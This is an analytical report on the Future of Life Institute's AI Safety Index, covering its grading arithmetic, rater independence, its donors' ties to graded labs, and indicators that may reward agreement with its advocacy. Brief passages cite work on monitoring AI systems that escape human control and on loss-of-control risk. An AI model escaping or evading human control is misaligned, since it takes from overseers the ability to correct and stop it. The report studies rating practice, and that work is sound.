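# Rater independence, funding and perceived advocacy bias in AI safety indexes

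## What are AI safety indexes, and what would make a rater independent?

An AI safety index is a published comparison in which an outside organization, the rater, grades or scores AI companies on their safety practices. A rater might ask whether a company tests new models for dangerous capabilities before release, what it has promised to do if a test finds them, and whether its employees can report a problem without losing their jobs. The companies are mostly frontier developers, or labs, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Critics of the indexes say that the graders formed their views on AI long ago, and that the raters take money from donors who have their own interests. Judging those criticisms requires knowing how grades are decided and what "independent" could mean for the people who give them.

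Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, uses the name "safety index" differently in *Toward a safer future* (2026), for a score of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This score tests a product, so a company could do well on it without having a whistleblowing policy. Grading a company's conduct takes far more judgment, which is why people argue about who does the grading.

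The main example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. FLI lists policy advocacy among its activities. It published its first index in 2024 and its fourth, the Summer 2026 edition, in July 2026. Related efforts include those of the nonprofit SaferAI, which rates the labs' published safety frameworks, and a Stanford group, which scores the labs' transparency.

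In its two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) names policymakers and the public as the intended readers and gives the aim as "creating reputational pressure" on companies to raise their standards. Most people will see the grades in the press, and FLI lists the New York Times, the Financial Times and Reuters among the outlets that covered the previous edition. Companies read them too. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, told Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey FLI sends to companies was already affecting their internal discussions. Tegmark is not a neutral source, and the response rate he cited had not risen. Five of nine companies answered in 2026, compared with five of eight for the winter edition half a year earlier.

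### How one grade comes about

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), for example, gave OpenAI an overall grade of C in the Summer 2026 edition. FLI first had to choose which companies to grade. According to its methodology, staff consulted the April 11 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, considered which companies were still investing in frontier systems, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. They chose nine: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai.

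FLI also chose the indicators, which are the items on which it gathers evidence, such as the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy. A domain is a group of indicators that receives a single grade. The summer edition has 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). FLI carried over 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use.

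Staff then collected evidence up to June 3, 2026. Most of it was public and came from technical reports on models, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news stories. To fill the gaps, FLI had emailed each company a 35-question survey on April 20, and five replied, including OpenAI. Staff organized the evidence into grading sheets, which listed facts about each company by indicator and noted the relevant Chinese, European and US state rules.

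The sheets went to seven outside experts, the panelists, who worked as volunteers. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company a letter grade in each and, if they wished, a short written rationale. The grading scale described absolute standards rather than a curve, so all nine companies could in principle fail. FLI set no weights within a domain, so a panelist grading Governance and Accountability could let one case of retaliation against an employee outweigh a well-drafted policy, or the reverse. FLI calls this discretionary weights.

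The rest is arithmetic. FLI converts letters into US grade points (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F), averages the panelists' grades in each domain, and averages the six domains. If $g_{p,d}$ is the number of points panelist $p$ gives a company in domain $d$, and $n_d$ panelists graded that domain, the company's score is

$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{p} g_{p,d}$$

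OpenAI received a C+ in Risk Assessment, a C in Current Harms, a C+ in Safety Frameworks, a D+ in Existential Safety, a C in Governance and Accountability and a B- in Information Sharing. Those six letters average 2.10, but its published score is 2.28. The likely reason is that the letters round down: all the published scores fit a rule by which a company gets the highest letter whose value it reaches, while the overall average uses the unrounded domain scores. By the same rule 2.28 is a C, because C+ starts at 2.3. (In the running text of the results chapter FLI gives OpenAI a C+. The C in the table is the one that fits the scale.)

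The overall results, with those of the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), were as follows.

| Company | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C (2.08) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D (1.10) |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D (1.12) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- (0.98) |
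| xAI | F (0.65) | D (1.17) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D (1.02) |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded |

No later edition had appeared by December 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition on its home page that day and had announced no successor in its newsletter.

OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C on a change of 0.03 points, and between the two editions FLI added two indicators while two panelists left and one joined. The lower letter is therefore almost no evidence that OpenAI behaved worse. Under the formula, a single panelist who marks a company one full letter higher in one domain raises its overall score by $1/(6n_d)$, which is at least 0.024 with seven panelists and would probably have been enough to restore the C+. Grading error is less likely to explain the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta, because the panelists would have to be wrong about the two companies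 by more than two-thirds of a letter on average, and in the same direction.

FLI did set the weight of each domain. Each counts for a sixth of the total whether it holds four indicators or ten, so an indicator in Existential Safety typically counts for more than one in Information Sharing.

### Four senses of independence

FLI describes its panel as independent. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) called the index a "third-party review". Axios, covering the same edition, cautioned that FLI has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its panelists are prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. Both descriptions can be accurate, because people use "independent" to mean at least four different things.

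The most familiar kind of independence is independence from the graded companies. A rater is independent in this sense if it takes no fees from them, owns none of their shares, needs no contract from them and gives them no say over the result. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) surveys companies about the "financial ties, governance ties, and material commercial dependency" of the outside evaluators who test their models, and in its findings it treats payment by the developer as a limit on an evaluator's independence. A rater can also depend on companies for information. FLI relies on the labs for most of its information and acknowledges that it cannot verify what they tell it.

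A nonprofit that accepts nothing from the labs still depends on donors, who may hold a stake in one lab or have a quarrel with another. Donors can influence a rater without giving instructions, since staff generally know where next year's budget comes from. This pressure can raise grades as well as lower them. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic's leaders fund nearly the whole AI safety field and that safety groups hold back criticism for fear of losing the money. The Center had just led a public statement against Anthropic, and a claim about why people stay silent is hard to check. But if the claim is true of any rater, that rater's grade for Anthropic would be too generous.

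A third category is personal ties, which are harder to detect from financial records. A panelist may have taught a lab's chief scientist, hope to place students at the lab, or have left it on bad terms. The Future of Life Institute states that it selected panelists for their expertise and for "absence of conflicts of interest", but its methodology includes no criteria for identifying a conflict. According to his biography, one panelist regularly advises industry leaders. This may be a tie, depending on which leaders he advises and on what terms.

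The last kind of independence is from prior views, meaning opinions on AI risk or policy that a panelist held before reading the evidence on a company. It is hard to think of an expert who would meet this standard. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has served on the panel for both recent editions, expressed such a view in a comment for the Future of Life Institute's winter edition. He wanted companies to prove that they could keep the yearly risk of losing control of their systems to one in a hundred million, which no lab is close to proving. He attributes that level to nuclear reactor requirements.

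A rater can be independent in one of these senses but not in another. A consultancy that works for the labs may have no opinion about superintelligence but depend too heavily on their fees to give a client a failing grade. A charity that has never taken money from a lab may have spent years campaigning for laws that the labs oppose.

### Stakes, views and suspicions

A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could sway someone's judgment. It is objectionable because the stake has nothing to do with whether the judgment is right. A panelist who owns shares in OpenAI, for example, gains from a good grade for the company whether or not it deserves one. A prior view, by contrast, is a belief about the question being judged. It may be mistaken, but the panelist may also have learned it from twenty years of work on the subject, and that work is presumably why the rater invited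 them.

The two would also affect the grades differently. The shareholder's bias favors one company, so it would show up in the ranking. Russell's standard, applied evenly, lowers every company's grade, and the grades stay low because panelists grade against absolute standards. Prior views therefore cast more doubt on the finding that no company did better than a C+ than on the finding that Anthropic is ahead of Meta.

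Panelists' prior views can affect the ranking as well, when companies differ on the question those views concern. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that FLI's approach penalizes open-weight developers, who release their models for anyone to download and modify. Even with identical evidence and no conflict of interest, a panelist who thinks such releases are reckless will mark Mistral down for them, while one who agrees with Mistral that they limit a few companies' power might mark it up.

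The standard remedies for a conflict of interest, selling shares or recusing oneself from a judgment, therefore do little about panelists' opinions. A rater that excluded everyone with a settled opinion on AI risk would lose most of the people who have studied it. Replacing them with people who think the danger is exaggerated would only swap one prior view for another.

A view becomes something like a stake once a person's job, reputation or fundraising depends on it, and this applies at least as much to organizations. Poor grades are more useful than good ones to a group that campaigns for regulation. Advocacy bias occurs when a rater's policy aims distort its grades. FLI's policy aims are not in dispute, but only evidence about the grades can show whether those aims have changed any of them.

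Until someone supplies that evidence, the bias is only perceived, meaning that readers suspect a distortion nobody has shown. Axios' caution is an example, since it didn't identify any grade as wrong. Suspicion can still weaken the index, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants it to work through reputation, and a bad grade hurts a company's reputation only among people who believe it. Few readers will go through the roughly 85 pages of grading sheets, so they judge the grades by who gave them. Those who do read the sheets still can't see how each panelist graded, because FLI keeps individual grades confidential. This presumably protects panelists from pressure by the companies, but it also hides whether the panelists with the strongest views gave the lowest marks. A company with an F has a strong reason to encourage the suspicion, so the fact that people voice it is weak evidence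 that it is correct.

### Where bias could enter

There are six points in FLI's procedure at which somebody makes a choice that could tilt the outcome.

| Step | Who decides | How bias could enter | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | FLI | A new entrant can create a new headline | One company's entry does not change another's grade |
| Indicators | FLI | Some items may track agreement with FLI's policy aims | FLI publishes the list and keeps it largely stable |
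| Evidence | FLI | Staff decide what goes on the sheets and how to word it | FLI publishes the sheets; companies can answer the survey |
| Panelists | FLI | FLI may invite people who share its concerns | FLI publishes names and biographies |
| Weights and grades | Panelists | Each can stress the indicators they care about most | Averaging, provided that their errors differ |
| Publicity | FLI, then the press | Writers select and compress the findings | Readers can compare the full text |

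According to its methodology, FLI controls five of the six steps and the panel controls one. FLI takes the indicators for Safety Frameworks from SaferAI and one of the Current Harms benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, which has been campaigning against Anthropic. Anthropic still leads the Current Harms domain, with a B-. The panel's independence is a fair answer to criticism of the grades and weights, but it doesn't address the five steps that FLI controls.

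The first step, choosing which companies to rate, has already affected what an index could report. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports as a key finding that one company each from the US, China and Europe failed. It could report this only because it added Mistral, the only European company, and kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when FLI made its selection. There are good reasons for both decisions, and neither changed any other company's score.

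At the last step, two changes in wording made the Future of Life Institute's panel sound harsher and more united than it does in the detailed findings. In those findings, one reviewer judges that Anthropic's retreat from its earlier commitments has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The executive summary attributes the phrase to "reviewers" and applies it to the retreats of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together. Axios then attributed the judgment to "the panel". A reviewer also called Anthropic's plan for controlling advanced AI "sensible but entirely inadequate". The summary drops "sensible" and presents "entirely inadequate" as the panelists' verdict on the efforts of four companies. Other panelists may well have agreed, and the changes may only reflect the ordinary shortening of a long document. They did not affect any grade.

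## Who pays the organizations that grade the labs, and what ties do the donors have?

FLI chooses the companies, indicators, evidence and panelists for its index, so a donor with influence over FLI could affect grades in several ways. FLI publishes enough about its finances to show which donors might have that influence. Much less information is available about the other raters' finances.

### One gift pays for almost everything at FLI

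Nearly all of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) money came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021 he gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile from the conservative Capital Research Center. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* fit that figure, showing contributions of $670.5 million in 2021, up from less than half a million the year before. On its *Finances* page, FLI describes the gift as unconditional and states that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

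The fortune shrank quickly through losses and grants. FLI lost $123.6 million on the sale of assets in 2021, and the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* show another $150.8 million of investment losses in 2022. FLI also gave away $372.7 million in 2022. According to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, which compiles grants from tax filings, FLI spent $162.6 million on setting up the Lightcone Foundation, a related organization. Kindora dates that grant to 2025, but FLI's grants in 2025 totaled only $26.7 million, and 2022 is the only year in which its grants were large enough to include it. Even if every grant on Kindora's list was made in 2022, at least $150 million of that year's giving went to recipients not on the list.

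Lightcone has since begun to send money back to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 record $45,197,838 from Lightcone, more than 99 percent of FLI's revenue, and note that FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board. FLI lists the same donation as unrestricted, at about €38.46 million, in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 show large gifts of investments from an unnamed donor. The donor was probably Lightcone too, because subtracting those gifts leaves an amount that matches the outside income FLI reported for each year.

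| Year | All contributions | From Lightcone, or as gifts of investments | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4,874,714 | $4,250,000 | $624,714 |
| 2024 | $21,136,620 | $21,050,000 | $86,620 |
| 2025 | $45,234,659 | $45,197,838 | $36,821 |

The 2023 remainder exactly matches the income that InfluenceWatch quotes from FLI for that year, which includes $600,000 from one individual. For 2024, FLI reported $85,000 from individual and new donors.

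In 2025, donors other than Lightcone together covered less than 0.1% of FLI's spending, although FLI's funding page mentions more than 1,800 donations from a wide range of donors since its founding. A donor who disliked a grade and threatened to stop giving would have had almost no leverage. Few nonprofits can ignore their donors to that extent, and FLI's claim to independence is strong on this point.

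No donor can discipline FLI either. If the index were careless or slanted, the power to correct it would rest with FLI's own five directors. The same pool of money pays for both the index and FLI's campaigning. FLI's spending on marketing and communications rose from $1.9 million in 2024 to $5.8 million in 2025, and in February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation. The accounts do not give a separate cost for the index. If FLI's policy aims influenced the index, that influence would come from inside the organization rather than from a donor's request.

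FLI may not be able to ignore donors for much longer. FLI gave Lightcone about $169 million, according to Kindora's figures, and Lightcone has probably returned some $70 million of it in three years. The rest would cover FLI at the 2025 rate for only about two more years, not counting investment returns and Lightcone's other grants, which don't appear in FLI's accounts.

### Musk and Tallinn

Elon Musk gave much less than Buterin, and earlier. In January 2015, almost ten years before FLI published its first index, he committed $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI was to administer the program, according to its announcement (in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). The money was for researchers around the world, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

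FLI did not record Musk's $10 million all at once. ProPublica shows contributions of $2.1 million in 2015, and total contributions from all donors since the start of that year did not pass $10 million until 2018. Either Musk paid in installments, or part of the money went to researchers by another route. InfluenceWatch also lists the Musk Foundation among FLI's funders, and Musk has been one of FLI's outside advisers.

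Neither OpenAI nor xAI existed when Musk made the gift. He co-founded OpenAI at the end of 2015, left its board in 2018, started xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. He now has a large stake in one company the index grades and a bitter dispute with another. FLI now says it accepts no donations from any AI company, and gives Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI" as examples. SpaceXAI is the current name of the company the index calls xAI.

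Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is much closer to FLI than Musk has been. He helped found FLI, has given it money in the past, and sits on its board without pay. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, it named him as the lead investor. FLI's funding page discusses Tallinn as a donor and director but does not mention that investment. The size of his current stake is unknown. FLI's rule against taking money from AI companies does not cover their shareholders.

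The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has changed how its *Finances* page describes Jaan Tallinn's role, but it still acknowledges that he, a donor, helps decide its positions. An earlier version, with figures for 2024, stated that "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn" donors do not influence FLI's positions. The current version describes him as an ordinary member of the five-person board, subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as his colleagues, and adds that no other donor has influence.

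The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) says a potential conflict exists when a financial interest might influence, or appear to influence, someone's judgment on FLI's behalf. A director with a potential conflict must tell the board and leave the meeting while the others decide whether the conflict is real. If it is, the director must also stay out of the final discussion and vote.

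On a plain reading of the policy, shares in Anthropic would be at least a potential conflict whenever the board discusses an index that grades Anthropic. But the procedure is designed for transactions, such as a contract with a director's company, and grading a lab isn't one. Only a general clause against using one's position to further outside interests applies to every decision. The policy covers directors, officers, committee members and staff, but doesn't mention panelists. FLI must keep minutes of how the board handles a conflict but doesn't have to publish them, so an outsider can't tell whether Tallinn has ever recused himself from a decision about the index, or whether the board makes such decisions at all.

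*Jaan Tallinn*, a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI, also lists him as a board member of the Center for AI Safety, the group that has been campaigning against Anthropic, and as a former investor director of DeepMind. Longterm Wiki's copy of FLI's Wikipedia entry lists another FLI director, Victoria Krakovna, as a DeepMind research scientist. If directors' ties influence the grades, not all of those ties would favor Anthropic.

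### What the other raters' records show

SaferAI's funding matters for two indexes, because FLI takes its Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI. The only grant to SaferAI with a confirmed amount is $100,000 from Manifund for research and education programs. Longterm Wiki's *General support for SaferAI* records it, but the site flags the entry as needing attention. Manifund passes on other people's money, so the entry doesn't identify the original donor. A grant this small is unlikely to be SaferAI's whole budget.

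No grant amounts, dates or conditions could be confirmed for two other raters. AI Lab Watch is a website on which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman scored the labs' safety practices, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is a university project. The missing information is not evidence that their funding comes without ties.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company's 2021 funding round, which Tallinn led. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

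FLI is the only rater with a documented link to Coefficient; no grant from Coefficient to SaferAI, AI Lab Watch or the Stanford index could be confirmed. An EA Forum profile lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy among FLI's past income, along with roughly $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. The $1.9 million is about 0.3 percent of what Buterin gave, which is relevant to critics' claim that FLI belongs to a network of donors around Coefficient. The Bull Moose Project makes that claim in a report that Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* discusses skeptically.

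### How money could reach a grade

A donor who owns part of a graded company gains when the company looks good, but the gain from one grade is tiny next to the value of a stake in Anthropic, and a deliberate scheme to collect it would be absurd. A more plausible worry is that someone who invested in a company because he thought it would be careful still thinks so, and that his colleagues know it. Equity of this kind may soon matter at other raters. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which tracks giving in the field, projects that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million in 2026, after nothing in 2025. Most of that foundation's wealth is its share of OpenAI. A rater that took its money would have a tie to OpenAI much like FLI's tie to Anthropic through Tallinn, but more direct, since the foundation also controls the company.

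By contrast, a donor with a grudge against a competitor gains when that competitor gets an F, and a list of shareholdings would not reveal this motive. Musk is the obvious case because his quarrel with OpenAI is public, but a less public feud would be harder to find.

The hope of future grants can also influence panelists. FLI has hardly needed to seek grants since 2021, but it makes many, and some have reached organizations that its panelists run. Kindora lists $365,000 for a collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell directs. It also lists about $2.5 million for a group of projects that includes Encode, which panelist Sneha Revanur founded and leads. Kindora's dates are unreliable, so the grants may be several years old.

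Neither grant gives the panelist a reason to prefer one lab to another. A grant from FLI could make a panelist reluctant to give grades that undercut FLI's message, which would lower every company's grade a little without changing the ranking. But Russell's views on AI risk long predate the index, so $365,000 is unlikely to explain them. FLI's claim that its panelists have no conflicts of interest would be easier to accept if the biographies in the index mentioned the grants.

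Funders have their largest effect by deciding which raters get started. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient's giving at $400 million in 226 grants in 2025, against $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety work. A team that wanted to grade the labs on catastrophic risk could approach these funders, but a team that considered such risk exaggerated and wanted to grade the labs on how widely they share their models would have to look elsewhere. This shapes the field even if no rater changes a judgment to please a donor, and comparing published grades can't detect it, because an index that never found a funder has no grades to compare.

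*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups watching for AI systems that escape human control need sustained funding from outside the industry. Such funding would protect these groups from the labs, but it would leave a few philanthropists to choose among them. FLI is a partial exception because Buterin's gift was large enough for it to start an index without asking Coefficient or anyone else for permission.

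### Do the grades follow the ties?

If donors' interests shape FLI's grades, Tallinn's stake in Anthropic should raise that company's grades, Musk's money should raise xAI's or lower OpenAI's, and Krakovna's job at Google DeepMind should raise Google DeepMind's. Buterin, whose gift provides nearly all the funding, has no known stake in any of the nine companies, so his gift gives no reason to expect a particular ranking.

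FLI has published four editions, and these four companies appear in all of them.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (6 companies) | C, 1st | D+, 3rd | D+, 2nd | D-, 5th |
| Summer 2025 (7 companies) | C+, 1st | C, 2nd | C-, 3rd | D, 4th |
| Winter 2025 (8 companies) | C+, 1st | C+, 2nd | C, 3rd | D, 4th |
| Summer 2026 (9 companies) | C+, 1st | C, 2nd | C, 3rd | F, 7th |

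The Musk predictions were wrong. In Summer 2026 xAI lost about half a grade point and received an F in three of the six domains, while OpenAI has held second place since the second edition. xAI did place fourth in 2025, ahead of Meta, but that rank meant little because only 0.15 points separated it from DeepSeek, three places lower, in the winter edition. Cumming (2025) also counted xAI among the "stragglers" in FLI's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Google DeepMind has stayed near the top but slipped from second place to third, which is at best weak support for a bias in its favor.

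The prediction from Tallinn's stake fits perfectly, since Anthropic has come first every time. This is much less incriminating than it looks. Let $I$ be the claim that Tallinn's stake raises Anthropic's grade, and $E$ the observation that Anthropic comes first. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(I\mid E)}{P(\text{not }I\mid E)}=\frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not }I)}\times\frac{P(E\mid I)}{P(E\mid \text{not }I)}$$

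The last fraction, which compares how likely a first place is with influence and without it, determines how much the result should change a reader's suspicion. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the stake affects the ranking and thinks Anthropic would certainly come first if it did. The reader also thinks Anthropic had an 80 percent chance of coming first on merit, because it discloses more than most of its rivals and has a more developed safety framework. The fraction is then 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the suspicion rises from 10 percent to about 12. A reader who thought Anthropic did not deserve first place would put its chances on merit far lower, and the result would raise that reader's suspicion much more, but the reader would need a reason for that opinion from outside the index.

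Anthropic's four first places are also not four separate pieces of evidence, because the editions share most of their indicators and several panelists, and Anthropic's practices carry over from one edition to the next. Whatever put it first in 2024, whether merit or favoritism, would probably have kept it there.

The same arithmetic makes xAI's F more informative. If Musk's old gift protected his company, the chance of an F would be perhaps one in ten. If it didn't, the chance might be six in ten, given how little xAI has done in several domains. A 10 percent suspicion that the gift protected xAI would then fall below 2 percent. The F is evidence only against leniency toward xAI. It doesn't show whether Tallinn's stake affected the grades or whether FLI's policy aims push every grade down.

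Even xAI's low grade counts against donor bias only if the prediction that such bias would raise the grade was made before looking at the grades. Otherwise, a critic could say afterwards that FLI had fallen out with Musk, its early donor, or that it failed xAI to look independent of him, and treat the low grade as proof of bias. The grades can't test for bias if a high grade and a low one both count as proof of it.

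The prediction about Anthropic has another problem. Tallinn's shares, Moskovitz's shares and the fear of losing Anthropic money that the Center for AI Safety alleges would each produce a high grade, so a first place doesn't show which of them, if any, was responsible. Timing might help separate their influence from merit, because Anthropic's value multiplied between 2024 and 2026 and any pull from a stake in it should have grown as well. Anthropic's grade has been a C+ in each of the last three editions, which is mild evidence against an effect that grows with the money but doesn't rule out a constant one.

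The size of Anthropic's lead also makes it hard to attribute to favoritism alone. In Summer 2026 Anthropic finished 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI, so favoritism would have had to raise Anthropic's average by more than a third of a letter in every domain. Tallinn assigns no grades. His influence would have to come through FLI staff's choice of indicators, evidence or panelists, and still affect the judgments of seven people who don't work for him. A smaller effect is easier to imagine, but it would not have changed who came first.

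How the staff wrote about Anthropic is therefore better evidence of whether they favored it than its rank is. Staff who wanted to please an Anthropic shareholder could have done so most easily in the executive summary, which they wrote themselves and which more people read than the grading sheets. Yet the summary in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition repeats a reviewer's complaint about Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" and mentions a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. The omission of "sensible" from the verdict on Anthropic's control plan also suggests that the staff did not favor the company. They may still have favored it elsewhere, for instance in choosing indicators, but an organization protecting a director's investment would be unlikely to write about Anthropic this way.

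## Do the criteria reward agreement with the rater's own views?

FLI campaigns for limits on AI development, and it also chose the 37 indicators used to grade companies. If some indicators give credit for supporting FLI's causes, a company could raise its grade by agreeing with FLI, without changing its models. This could happen without any donor's involvement, so the evidence on funding can't show whether it does.

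### What FLI has campaigned for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began its best-known campaign in March 2023 with the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter lists 31,810 signatures. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, said in its announcement *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that FLI initiated the letter. FLI's newsletter that month described the letter as "advocating for a pause on training large models".

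The Superintelligence Statement followed in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and there is strong public support. The ban has no end date, whereas the 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months. FLI made endorsing the Statement an indicator in the next edition of the index, published that December.

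The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has always said that it wants the index to change what companies do. It hopes that reputational pressure will counteract competition that may reward profits over safety. "The purpose of this is not to shame anybody," Max Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum when the first edition came out in December 2024, in an interview quoted in a DeepLearning.AI forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. He wanted to give companies a reason to improve, and hoped executives would treat the grades as universities treat the U.S. News & World Report rankings, which they may dislike but still try to climb. In FLI's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), he also said the index would show the public where the labs stand. He was blunter by July 2026, when Axios quoted him as saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff".

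These remarks are consistent. Reputational pressure works only if a low grade is unpleasant, but the unpleasantness can be a means rather than the goal. Tegmark's comparison with universities shows why the choice of indicators matters. A university trying to climb a ranking works on whatever the ranking measures. If the labs respond the same way, FLI's pressure applies to every indicator, including whether a company has endorsed FLI's own Statement.

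### Four indicators in Information Sharing

Four of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain are the most open to the charge that they reward agreement with the rater's own views. The definitions and reasons below come from the Future of Life Institute's summer edition.

| Indicator | Definition | FLI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement of the Superintelligence Statement | Whether a company has backed calls to "prohibit superintelligence development" until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable | Signing commits people publicly to "restraint at the highest capability frontier" |
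| Survey engagement | "Which companies voluntarily completed and submitted FLI's detailed safety survey" | None on the grading sheet; elsewhere, to fill gaps in public disclosure |
| Extreme-risk transparency | "Whether company leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic AI risks and proactively communicate those concerns" | Labs know the most about capabilities and warning signs, and their statements affect how society prepares |
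| Policy engagement | "Company involvement in shaping AI safety laws" | It can reveal which firms take "a proactive stance on raising the bar for sensible protections" |

The endorsement indicator is the clearest case of companies getting credit for agreeing with FLI. Two companies with the same tests, safeguards and whistleblowing policy would score differently on it if one supported the ban and the other didn't. In describing the indicator, FLI presents the Statement as the work of a broad coalition and doesn't mention its own part in it. The grading sheets don't call it FLI's statement until five pages later, in an entry on Z.ai.

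One of FLI's own key findings suggests that a signature on a petition is weak evidence that the signer's company is careful about safety. FLI reports that leaders' reassuring public messages diverge from their companies' conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

The survey indicator rewards companies for cooperating with FLI rather than agreeing with it. There is a good reason for this, since FLI publishes the answers in full and the public learns less when a company refuses. But a company that responds can gain twice, once for responding and once for what it discloses. Meta, for example, described its internal whistleblowing policy in the survey, and the panel used that description in grading the company on Governance and Accountability. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions and still counts as having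 submitted the survey.

For extreme-risk transparency, FLI looks at how often, how specifically and how prominently leaders discuss catastrophic outcomes, and asks that they do so in an evidence-based way. A leader who studied the evidence and concluded that the danger was small would gain little, because the indicator gives credit only for acknowledging the risk. FLI notes on the sheet that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has become slightly more optimistic, and that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics". The sheet also lists as evidence signatures on another petition, a statement on extinction risk that David Krueger, one of the panelists, initiated.

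The definition of policy engagement is neutral about which side a company takes, but the grading scale for the Information Sharing and Public Messaging domain is not. An A describes a company that "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards". Mixed or neutral positions fit a C, and discouraging stronger oversight fits a D. Read literally, a lab could publish everything FLI asks for and still miss an A by staying out of politics. This is somewhat less obvious on the scorecard, which shortens the domain's name to Information Sharing.

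Lobbying does more than express an opinion, however, because a lab that helps defeat a testing requirement also changes what its competitors have to do. That may affect safety more than anything in the lab's own policies. But a company can also oppose a bill because it is badly written. Anthropic raised concerns about California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large models, before its chief executive gave the bill cautious support. A panelist has to decide whether such objections were sincere and whether the bill was good, and panelists who favor regulation will probably be harder to convince that an objection was sound.

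### The Existential Safety domain

Existential Safety covers how well companies are preparing for extreme risks from systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges that existential risk strategy is "a dimension not explicitly addressed in leading governance frameworks", but includes the domain because it considers planning for such risks a pressing need. It cites a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in support. Bengio signed the pause letter and sat on FLI's first grading panel, so he is hardly an outside authority, although his co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, two of the best-known computer scientists.

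Governments have taken up parts of the idea. According to FLI's grading sheets, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to report a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warns of a loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival. But a duty to report accidents is much narrower than the duty to plan for superintelligence that FLI wants.

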